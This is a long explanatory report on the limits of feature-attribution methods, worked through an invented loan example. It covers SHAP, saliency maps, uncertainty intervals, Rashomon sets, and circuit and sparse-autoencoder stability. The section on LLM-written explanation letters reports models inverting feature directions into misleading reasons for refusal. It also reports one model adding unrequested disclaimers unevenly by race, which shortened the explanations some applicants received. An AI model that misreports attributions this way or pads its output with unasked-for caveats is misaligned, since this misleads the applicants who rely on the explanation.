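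If, for example, SHAP values typically scatter by 0.01 among people with the same feature value, ε is 0.0001. With four features, the bound is 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.04, or four percentage points of risk. With 13 features, the same scatter allows a typical error of 0.13. These are upper limits on an average, so the real average error may be much smaller, but the error for a particular patient could exceed the limit.

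The doctor's explanation card shows this in a plot. The software finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and draws their SHAP values for age as dots, with a line fitted through them. It then varies the age of each person in the region, holding the other features fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the gap between them is narrow, the fitted line is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction in that region, but if it is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot for that purpose.

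The "similar" patients on the example card range from 29 to 62 years old, with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, so a doctor might not consider them similar. According to the card, the plot "roughly" reflects the effect of age, but a doctor can't judge from that word how wide an envelope is too wide. The model classifies any patient with a score above zero as sick, so its SHAP values are shares of that score, not percentage points of risk.

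*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already advised against such explanations outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. A region with a narrow envelope is probably one of those settings. The card helps by showing the reader whether the patient is in such a region.

### Does the feature cause the outcome?

A plot can correctly show how age affects the prediction without showing how age affects the heart. Günther and colleagues treat the idea that SHAP reveals real-world relationships as a separate common misinterpretation. A model can rely on anything that helps it predict, including the consequences of a disease or a stand-in for something nobody recorded. In the invented loan example, a short account history may raise the predicted risk because people with short histories tend to be young or new to the country.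 Keeping an account open longer might not make them any more able to repay.

Some clinical papers now warn readers that attribution scores don't show causal effects. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, on predicting calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, ranks age, sex and high blood pressure highest and describes the rankings as "model-attribution results rather than causal effects". It adds that a variable's score may partly reflect information it shares with related predictors. This wording is short enough for a model card. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns more specifically that a high score for embryo quality is no evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth.

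*A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* does use causal language, describing Shapley values as a method for "quantifying causal effects". The researchers used a causal model, so their claim depends on whether that model has the right causes and effects. They still concede that the values don't necessarily predict what treatment will change, because a treatment can alter several variables at once and patients may compensate for it. If even a causal model needs this caution, a report on an ordinary credit model has no basis for using the word "causes".

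### Advice that comes with a range

Someone whose loan application fails may care more about what would change the result than about how the prediction is divided among the features. A counterfactual explanation addresses this by giving a set of feature values, similar to the applicant's, for which the model's output would have been different.

Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she would reach $14,000 at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. The counterfactual guarantees success only for one exact combination of values, and in a complicated model any of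 her assumptions can fail.

Their loan card, which they built from a simple decision tree and public German credit data, gives the applicant this missing information:

| Part of the loan card | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Advice | The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. Opening a savings account and saving 100 DM (Deutschmarks) should lead to approval. |
| Where the advice holds | Savings are above 100 DM and the applicant has not opened a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference. |
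| What could void it | Opening a checking account, or changes in other features such as the applicant's job or number of dependants. |
| Who gets the same advice | Similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings. |

The condition about the checking account shows why the range matters. A person might ordinarily open one while getting their finances in order, and a reader wouldn't guess from the advice alone that this could undo the benefit of saving. A second card, for income prediction, recommends a master's degree and a longer working week, but that advice also unexpectedly stops holding if the person goes beyond a master's degree.

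These ranges are easy to find in a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no tests and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. The tests leading to the approved group set the limits within which the advice holds. For other types of model, the provider would need to do more work to find them.

The loan card still has gaps. It advises saving 100 DM, but the stated range is above 100 DM, so an applicant with exactly 100 DM can't be sure that is enough. The card also leaves out what happens if the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns. "Because you do not have savings" is stronger than the method supports, since a different change might also have led to approval.

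Günther and colleagues suggest that cards like these could help providers meet Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency towards deployers. They prove when the statements on a card are informative, but leave the question of whether people who read the cards make fewer mistakes to future work. They also acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card and hope someone will design a simpler one.

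### Averages over many cases

Model cards usually describe a model as a whole, so a SHAP result in one is likely to be a ranking of features. The ranking usually uses the mean absolute SHAP value, which is calculated by dropping the plus or minus sign from each person's SHAP value for a feature and averaging over everyone. This average shows how strongly a feature tends to move predictions but not in which direction.

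A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 0.30 to the predicted risk in an additive version of the invented loan model, and 5% of applicants have one. The feature's SHAP value is +0.285 for them and −0.015 for everyone else. Its mean absolute value is less than 0.03, so bankruptcy ranks below a feature that moves each applicant's prediction by 0.04, even though it may decide the outcome for the applicants who have one. A report that includes such a ranking should also show the direction of each effect and the results for relevant subgroups.

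A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, though an auditor might read it that way. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give a counterexample using a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The output depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because SHAP mixes values from different data points, so it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The researchers chose the function's outputs for those combinations so that the effects cancelled out.

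*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a similar problem for single predictions: an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. Both papers prove that such cases exist, but neither shows that they are common. But auditors also have to consider deliberate concealment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

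Before computing SHAP values, the analyst can shuffle each column of the data separately, so that the data include unusual combinations of feature values. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is still small after this, removing the feature provably has little effect on the predictions. An auditor who wants to write "the model does not use age" should ask for this version of the test. Even then, the model could still use other features that stand in for age.

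### What a highlighted region shows

Readers can misinterpret saliency maps in a similar way. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines these maps correctly but then describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which a reader will easily take to mean that the network recognised what is there. The map shows only which pixels the score is sensitive to, not what the network recognised or why those pixels matter.

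*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from attribution maps than they support. The researchers trained a small network to tell the handwritten digits 4 and 9 apart. On an image of a 4, the map was bright along the vertical stem and the crossbar. After removing 95% of the network, they found that the map looked much the same and concluded that the smaller network "preserves reasoning". But the two networks could still combine the same pixels differently, so the maps support only the claim that both networks' scores were sensitive to similar parts of that image.

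Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, produces smoother heatmaps. It works on an internal layer of the network, where the image has been reduced to a coarse grid. It weights each channel of that layer by its average gradient, adds the channels together and keeps only the positive values. The software then enlarges the grid to fit the original image. The smooth edges of a highlighted region therefore come partly from the enlargement, so a doctor shouldn't treat them as the outline of a lesion. Because the method drops negative values, the heatmap also leaves out evidence against the class.

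Even a simple comparison can be hard to read from a saliency map. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested 50 people, who looked at maps for pictures with captions and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. The researchers had separate evidence that the picture mattered far more. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The study is old and used only two kinds of map, but it is a good reason to include a sentence of explanation with any published heatmap.

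A report's interpretation of an attribution score needs to stay close to the evidence. In *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (2023), a language model received a description of a heatmap for a picture of a go-kart. When the researchers asked about the network's possible shortcomings, the language model suggested that the training data might not be suitable for detecting human drivers. A heatmap for a single picture can't show whether that is true.

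### When a language model writes the explanation

Companies can also use language models to turn SHAP values into letters for customers. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models do this. They trained prediction models on four public datasets about credit, employment and education. From each dataset, they selected 100 people whom the prediction model had put in the unfavourable group. Each language model then wrote a short explanation using the person's details, the typical values among accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values.

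A sixth language model extracted the claims from each text. The researchers compared these claims with the SHAP results to check whether the text gave the right feature values, gave the right direction for each feature's influence, and put the features in the right order.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order | Correct direction, credit data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
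| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

Errors of direction are the most serious, because they mislead an applicant about whether something helped or hurt. In 86% of these errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. This is consistent with the loan card above, where opening a checking account could invalidate the advice. An applicant who believed the letter might open an account and make their position worse.

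In a third of the student cases, all three top features favoured passing, so the language model had no good reason to give for the unfavourable decision. Two of the language models presented some of these features as risks. One text told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Such cases may be rarer in practice, since the researchers set the cut-off for an unfavourable decision at a predicted risk of only 10%.

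The errors affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men. This gap arose because the model kept wrongly describing one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage, and more women than men had that much experience, not because of sex itself. The two most accurate language models showed no such gaps in accuracy, but in the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer about discrimination for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones when it knew their race. The disclaimers used up part of the word limit, so the applicants who got them received less explanation.

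An organisation can catch many of these errors automatically by comparing the text with the SHAP table. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested this kind of check and found that it wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) also used a similar check to correct texts. In the worst of four batches from a DeepSeek model, the check flagged 31 of 100 texts, some of them by mistake. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the texts in response to the reported errors, only three were still flagged. When the researchers added a reviewer to improve the flow of the writing, at least 25 were still flagged. The reviewer sometimes suggested reversing the stated direction of a feature's influence to match common sense.

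*From XAI to Stories* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that language models accurately report whatever information they receive, and that the choice of model matters far more than whether the input includes attributions. Both results could be right if the errors come mostly from weaker models and from features whose influence is surprising. But an applicant most needs the letter to be accurate about those surprising features.

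A well-written explanation isn't necessarily useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a study in which machine-written explanations scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality, but found in its own tests that such quality didn't translate into usefulness for decisions. A text can also match the SHAP table and still mislead readers about causes, a risk that *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also raises. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe these texts as stories that link features to the decision by cause and effect, a format that encourages this misreading. A person therefore needs to check the text's causal wording as well as its numbers.

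### The loan example in three versions

The bank in the invented example could describe the same result in any of these ways:

| Version | What the report could say about the invented applicant |
|---|---|
| Wrong | "High debt raises this applicant's chance of default by 15 points, so paying it off would cut the risk to 32%." |
| Vague | "Debt ratio was an important factor in the bank's decision." |
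| Correct | "The model predicts a default risk of 47% for this applicant, compared with an average of 20% for all applicants. Of the 27-point difference, SHAP assigns +15 points to the debt ratio, +10 to missed payments, +5 to short account history and −3 to income. These figures do not show how the risk would change if the applicant paid off debt." |

The wrong version treats a share of the prediction as a cause of default. It then subtracts that share from 47%, which assumes that the model is additive and that clearing the debt would bring its share to exactly zero. The vague version is hard to dispute, but it leaves out the direction, the size and the comparison group. It also mixes up the model's prediction with the bank's decision, which depends on how much risk the bank will accept.

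The correct version is longer, and the applicant still can't tell from it what to do. To provide that guidance, the bank can rerun the model with a lower debt ratio and everything else unchanged, then report the new prediction and the conditions under which it holds.

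## How uncertain is a single method's result?

The correct version of the invented loan report attributes 15 points of the applicant's risk to the debt ratio, but it doesn't show how uncertain that figure is. If the bank's analysts repeated the work from the beginning, they might get 12 points or 18, for several unrelated reasons. An interval around the 15 may cover only one of those reasons, so a report that includes an interval needs to state what varied.

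For one method applied to one task, the uncertainty has five main sources:

| Source | How to measure it | Does more computation reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the estimate | Repeat the calculation with new random seeds, or compute an interval | Yes |
| Background data | Redraw the background sample, or use another comparison group | Only the part that comes from a small sample |
| Small changes of the input | Explain slightly altered copies of the case | No, apart from any sampling error mixed in |
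| Lack of faithfulness | Randomise the model, or remove the top-scoring features | No |
| Retraining | Train the model again with new seeds or resampled data | No, but it measures the spread more precisely |

### Sampling error

LIME's scores vary from run to run because it samples randomly. The simplest way to measure this variation is to run LIME 100 times on the same case with different seeds and look at the spread of the scores.

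*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that get an interval from a single run instead. They fit the same weighted formula as LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features, but treat each feature's score as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The distribution starts wide and narrows as the software collects the model's predictions for more altered copies of the input. This gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the score if the method's assumptions hold.

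In one example, the researchers explained a prediction about whether a US defendant would be rearrested. With 100 altered copies, the intervals for the features overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature. Ordinary LIME gave a definite-looking ranking both times, but the rankings contradicted each other.

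Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals did so between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and class, and BayesSHAP's did so between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time. At the lowest rate, about one interval in eight did not contain the score, compared with the one in twenty expected of a 95% interval. On German credit data, the closest of their datasets to the loan example, BayesSHAP's intervals contained the score 89.6% of the time.

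The researchers also derived how many altered copies, N, a given precision requires:

N ∝ s² / (π̄ × W²)

Here W is the desired width of the interval, s² is the error of the fitted formula and π̄ is the average closeness of the copies to the original case. Halving the width takes four times as many copies. The number needed also varies greatly between cases, and for images of the handwritten digit 4, the strictest precision levels required from 200 to 20,000 copies. Software that uses the same default number for every case will therefore explain some predictions much less precisely than others.

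Using more copies eventually removes this error, but no other. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the scores shrinks to zero, while the mismatch between the simple formula and the model settles at a fixed level. In their test, the "true" score was the best score the simple formula could give. If the model is sharply curved around an applicant, the interval can be very narrow even when the formula describes the model poorly there.

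### Background data and small changes of input

SHAP values depend on a background sample, the people whose data fill in the features that the software hasn't fixed yet. Using a few people instead of the whole dataset adds sampling error. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, measured this on US census data by checking how far the SHAP values for 2,000 people were from adding up to the right total. The error stopped falling noticeably at about 50 background people, and the researchers used 500 to be safe. This check covers only the total, so it would miss errors that cancel out between two features.

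Increasing the sample size does not help decide which comparison group to use. If the average predicted risk were 0.12 among the people the invented bank had approved, the applicant's SHAP values against that group would add up to 0.35 instead of 0.27. Each total is correct for its own comparison group, so an interval spanning both would be meaningless.

A neighbourhood test checks whether nearly identical cases get similar explanations. Slack and colleagues measured this with the local Lipschitz value. To calculate it, they compared the original case with others within a small distance of it, divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input for each, and kept the largest ratio. A high value means that a tiny difference between two applicants can produce very different explanations.

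BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP on this measure, across 40 test cases per comparison, though BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on the German credit data. Since the models being explained were the same, part of the original instability must have come from the estimation. The rest may reflect how the models themselves behave. If the bank's model has a sharp cut-off near an applicant's debt ratio, a faithful explanation should change there, and extra computation won't remove that change.

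An analyst can separate the two by also rerunning the explanation on the same input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) keeps these tests separate in its framework for a related kind of explanation, which assigns a prediction's uncertainty to its features. If the scores vary as much across reruns for one applicant as they do between neighbours, the analyst should use more samples before drawing any conclusion about the model.

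### Stable but unfaithful

An explanation can be the same every time and still reveal little about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for several popular methods that highlight pixels. They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the saliency map after each layer. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

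Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when nothing the network had learned was left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Repeated runs would not have exposed the problem, because each would have given the same map.

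With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer who saw only the size of each score could have mistaken a map from the damaged network for one from the intact network.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to a medical explanation that stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random.

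*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was clear which object a good map should highlight. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Guided Backpropagation's original failure may therefore have come partly from the use of images with a single central object, where any reasonable map highlights the same region.

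Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Passing the check isn't enough to support that conclusion. It shows that the map depends on the learned weights, but such a map could still misrepresent how the model uses the image.

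A more direct test is to remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. But the analyst has to replace the removed values with something, and the result can depend on the replacement. Schiller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such faithfulness measures can be statistically unreliable, and advise against using them alone. For now, a report can list which faithfulness checks an explanation passed, but can't convert them into an error bar.

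### Many models that fit almost equally well

Retraining raises a different problem. The bank has one model, but with another random seed or a slightly different set of past loans it would have had another, perhaps just as accurate and with different reasons for its predictions. Statisticians call the collection of models that fit the data about equally well the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Formally, for a class of models H and a tolerated error ε, it is

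R(H, ε) = {h in H : average error of h on the data ≤ ε}

Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on the same artificial data, which they designed so that two features, x₁ and x₂, played identical roles. All five predicted well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91. Yet for the case the researchers examined, x₂ had the larger SHAP value in four networks and x₁ did in the fifth. Averaging over the five would have ranked x₂ first, although the network that ranked x₁ first was the second most accurate.

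Laberge and colleagues propose showing readers only the statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. They first check whether all the models place the prediction on the same side of the average. They then keep the features whose SHAP values have the same sign in every model and compare those features in pairs. Feature A ranks above feature B only if A's value, ignoring sign, is at least as large as B's in every model.

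The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. In the example with five networks, x₁ and x₂ both rank above a third feature, x₃, but are not ranked against each other. The fourth feature, which had no effect on the outcome in the simulated data, is left out of the ranking because its sign differs between networks.

Checking every model individually is usually impossible, but some types of model allow a shortcut. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its SHAP values are the averages of those trees' SHAP values. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees on the census data, which record whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. The lowest SHAP value that any such forest could give a feature is the average of that feature's 798 lowest single-tree values. To compare two features,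 the software applies the same calculation to the difference between their SHAP values.

The method still leaves plenty to report. When it was applied to house prices, overall quality was the main reason for one expensive house's high valuation in every good model. The sizes of the first floor, second floor and garage mattered less, and their order of importance varied between models. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model, but the direction of its effect varied among good models, so the explanation left it out.

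Such an omission could be a problem in an audit. Laberge and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They trained models to imitate its scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the difference. Among models with a training loss up to 2% higher, some gave race the opposite sign, but age mattered most in all of them.

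The researchers warn that these models were imitations using seven features, whereas the original tool uses 137. Even with full access to the tool, an auditor shouldn't leave race out of the report because the models disagree. A reader could take its absence to mean that race plays no part, when the evidence allows for models in which it does. The report should therefore list, next to the partial order, the features whose sign is unsettled.

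Agreement among models can also mislead, because a SHAP value of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, as a counterexample by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows. For one woman in the census data, every forest gave sex a SHAP value close to zero. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to show that none of its models relied on gender, which goes too far, since the forests also used marital status and relationship, and these could stand in for sex.

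If every model must agree, one disagreeing model among 1,000 is enough to block a statement. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that the disagreeing model is still a good one by the standard the analyst chose. Requiring unanimity also rules out circular rankings, which a majority vote can produce. Suppose three models rank three features as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three models put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so a majority vote ranks the features in a circle.

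A more serious weakness is the choice of the tolerance, ε. A larger tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer statements, and nobody has a settled rule for choosing it. Laberge and colleagues plot how many statements survive at each tolerance and look for a value where a small increase would make little difference. Their exact methods cover additive models, kernel ridge regression (a way of fitting smooth curves) and random forests. For neural networks, they acknowledge that the set of admitted models may be too large to estimate realistically.

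### Which signs and which order can the bank report?

Suppose the invented bank retrains its loan model 1,000 times, each time with a new random seed and a new bootstrap sample of its records. To make a bootstrap sample, the software draws records at random from the original dataset, with replacement, until the sample is the same size as the original. Some records therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The retrained models all predict about equally well. The bank computes the applicant's SHAP values for each model, using the same background data, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the values for each feature.

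| Invented loan example | SHAP value | 95% interval | Claim the interval supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | Positive share |
| Missed payments | +0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Positive share |
| Short account history | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | None about the sign |
| Debt ratio minus missed payments | +0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | None about which is larger |

The intervals for debt ratio and missed payments lie entirely above zero, so the bank can report that both contribute to the applicant's above-average risk. The interval for short account history includes zero, so the bank can't report whether it raises or lowers the risk. The bank hasn't computed an interval for income, so the value of −0.03 doesn't support a claim about direction either.

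To rank the two features, the bank needs the last row. The bank calculates that row by subtracting one feature's SHAP value from the other's within each retrained model and taking the middle 95% of the differences. Because this interval includes zero, the bank can't say that debt ratio matters more than missed payments, even though 0.15 is larger than 0.10.

Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap isn't a reliable substitute for calculating the interval for the difference. The separate intervals extend 0.06 and 0.05 on either side of their centres. If the two values varied independently and roughly followed a bell curve, the interval for the difference would extend √(0.06² + 0.05²), or about 0.08, on either side. The bank's interval extends 0.07, which implies that the two values have a slight tendency to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.2. If the correlation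 were 0.8, the interval for the difference would run from about 0.01 to 0.09, which would settle the order even though the separate intervals would be unchanged and still overlap.

The partial order for this applicant is therefore very short. Debt ratio and missed payments both have a positive share, but neither ranks above the other, and short account history is not included. Requiring all the retrained models to agree would be stricter still, because a 95% interval ignores the most extreme 5% of them. The 95% also applies to each of the four intervals in the table separately, so the chance that all four hold at once could be as low as 80%.

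These limits apply to claims meant to hold after retraining. With only four features, the bank can calculate exact SHAP values for the model it used, given a background sample, and in that model debt ratio does have the larger share. That result can go in a letter about this one decision, but it shouldn't go in a model card that will stay in use after the next retraining or in a report that draws conclusions about borrowers in general.

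### Circuits that change with the sample

Findings about the inside of language models have the same problem, and few are reported with intervals. A circuit is a small part of a network that appears to produce a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To find one, researchers replace the activity on each internal connection with its value for an altered prompt and measure how the output changes. They average these effects over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Because this takes a lot of computation, most researchers estimate the effects from gradients.

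Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable such circuits are in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. When they calculated the effects exactly, a connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its average. With a common gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Better estimates can reduce the variation added by estimation, but the variation in the exact effects comes from the model itself.

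The researchers then drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for the circuit again using each sample. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. For comparison, two circuits of 20 connections with 14 in common would score about 0.54. With new prompts from the same generator, the average was 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799. Bootstrap samples leave out about a third of the original prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

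Analysts' settings mattered even more in some cases. Méloux and colleagues ran one method on a single task in a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, using two combinations of settings. One combination produced a circuit with 28 connections and the other produced a circuit with 10. The Jaccard index was 0.086, which means the circuits shared three connections. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was preferable by this standard test of faithfulness.

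Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. By that standard, the average circuit in their study would need a warning. However, they studied small models on simple tasks. The index also counts every connection equally, so a low score could hide a core of connections that stays the same while others change.

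Some of the instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a revised method, CEAP. Its circuits are about as faithful as those from the older method and at least as stable under resampling. The paper also finds that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits. A researcher who mixes templates is therefore averaging over several mechanisms, however many prompts they use.

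### Features and labels that don't hold up

Retraining an SAE on the same model can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, identical except for the random seed, shared only 30% of their features. The overlap tended to be greater for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of the features reappeared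 in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

Ten times as much training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%, where it levelled off. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the model's activity less accurately.

The unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. They also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing up a real structure in different ways. More computation can't make a single autoencoder's features stable across runs, but a developer that trains several autoencoders can identify the features that recur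 and note this when reporting them.

A convincing label cannot replace this test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for the resulting features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Saliency maps that look much the same after randomisation can mislead in the same way.

Even a stable feature can have a label that fits only some of its activations. Labels are often based on a feature's strongest activations, and its weaker activations may involve something else. *FADE* (2025), which scores labels on four measures, found that many inaccurate labels had very low purity, meaning that the feature also responded to text unrelated to the label. Giving the labelling model more examples improved the labels' fit to the activations but did not significantly change their faithfulness.

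*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Text written to match that label didn't activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The example was selected to demonstrate the paper's own labelling method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

A stricter test would cover the whole range of a feature's activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such a test. One language model writes labels from strong and weak examples, and a different one tests them on fresh text from every quarter of the activation range. A harder version adds near misses, which are passages where a similar feature is active but the labelled one isn't.

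Few readers of a system card could tell whether a label such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" had gone through a similar process. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, also takes its labels from the strongest examples, but it is more careful with them, presenting them as brief aids to reading its results, "not as definitive names for model circuits".

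## What should a report say when methods disagree?

The intervals in the bank's table cover only SHAP values. Many analysts run several methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict even when the software computes each one exactly.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who use methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always apply more than one method to a prediction, and 21 of the 25 said they had often run into disagreement between them.

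The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, and usually looked at the top five to ten. They also counted it as disagreement if two methods gave a top feature opposite signs (19 people), ordered the top features differently (18), or reversed the order of two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score (16). They didn't count different raw scores as disagreement. All but one of the 25 said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, since LIME's are coefficients in a fitted formula and SHAP's are shares of a prediction. A report therefore shouldn't plot LIME and SHAP scores on the same scale.

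One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it. They said they could trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second, even though running different explanation software on a model doesn't change how reliable the model is.

### Measuring disagreement in the loan example

Suppose the invented bank tries a second method on its applicant. The software replaces the applicant's value for one feature at a time with values from other applicants, keeps the other three features fixed, and records how much the average prediction changes. For each feature, SHAP averages this comparison with seven others. A plus sign means the applicant's own value raises the predicted risk.

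| Position | SHAP | Invented second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio (+) | Missed payments (+) |
| 2 | Missed payments (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Short account history (+) | Debt ratio (+) |
| 4 | Income (−) | Short account history (−) |

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, which compares the k highest-ranked features of explanations A and B:

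feature agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

The ranking ignores plus and minus signs. Three other measures also use the top k features but set stricter conditions, and the last two in this table use the full rankings.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top threes with the same sign | 2/3 |
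| Rank agreement | Features in both top threes at the same position | 0 |
| Signed-rank agreement | Features in both top threes with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 3 of 6 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 |

Debt ratio and missed payments appear in both top threes with a plus sign, but both change position. The four features' ranks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2 places. The squares of these differences add up to 10, so the standard formula gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0.

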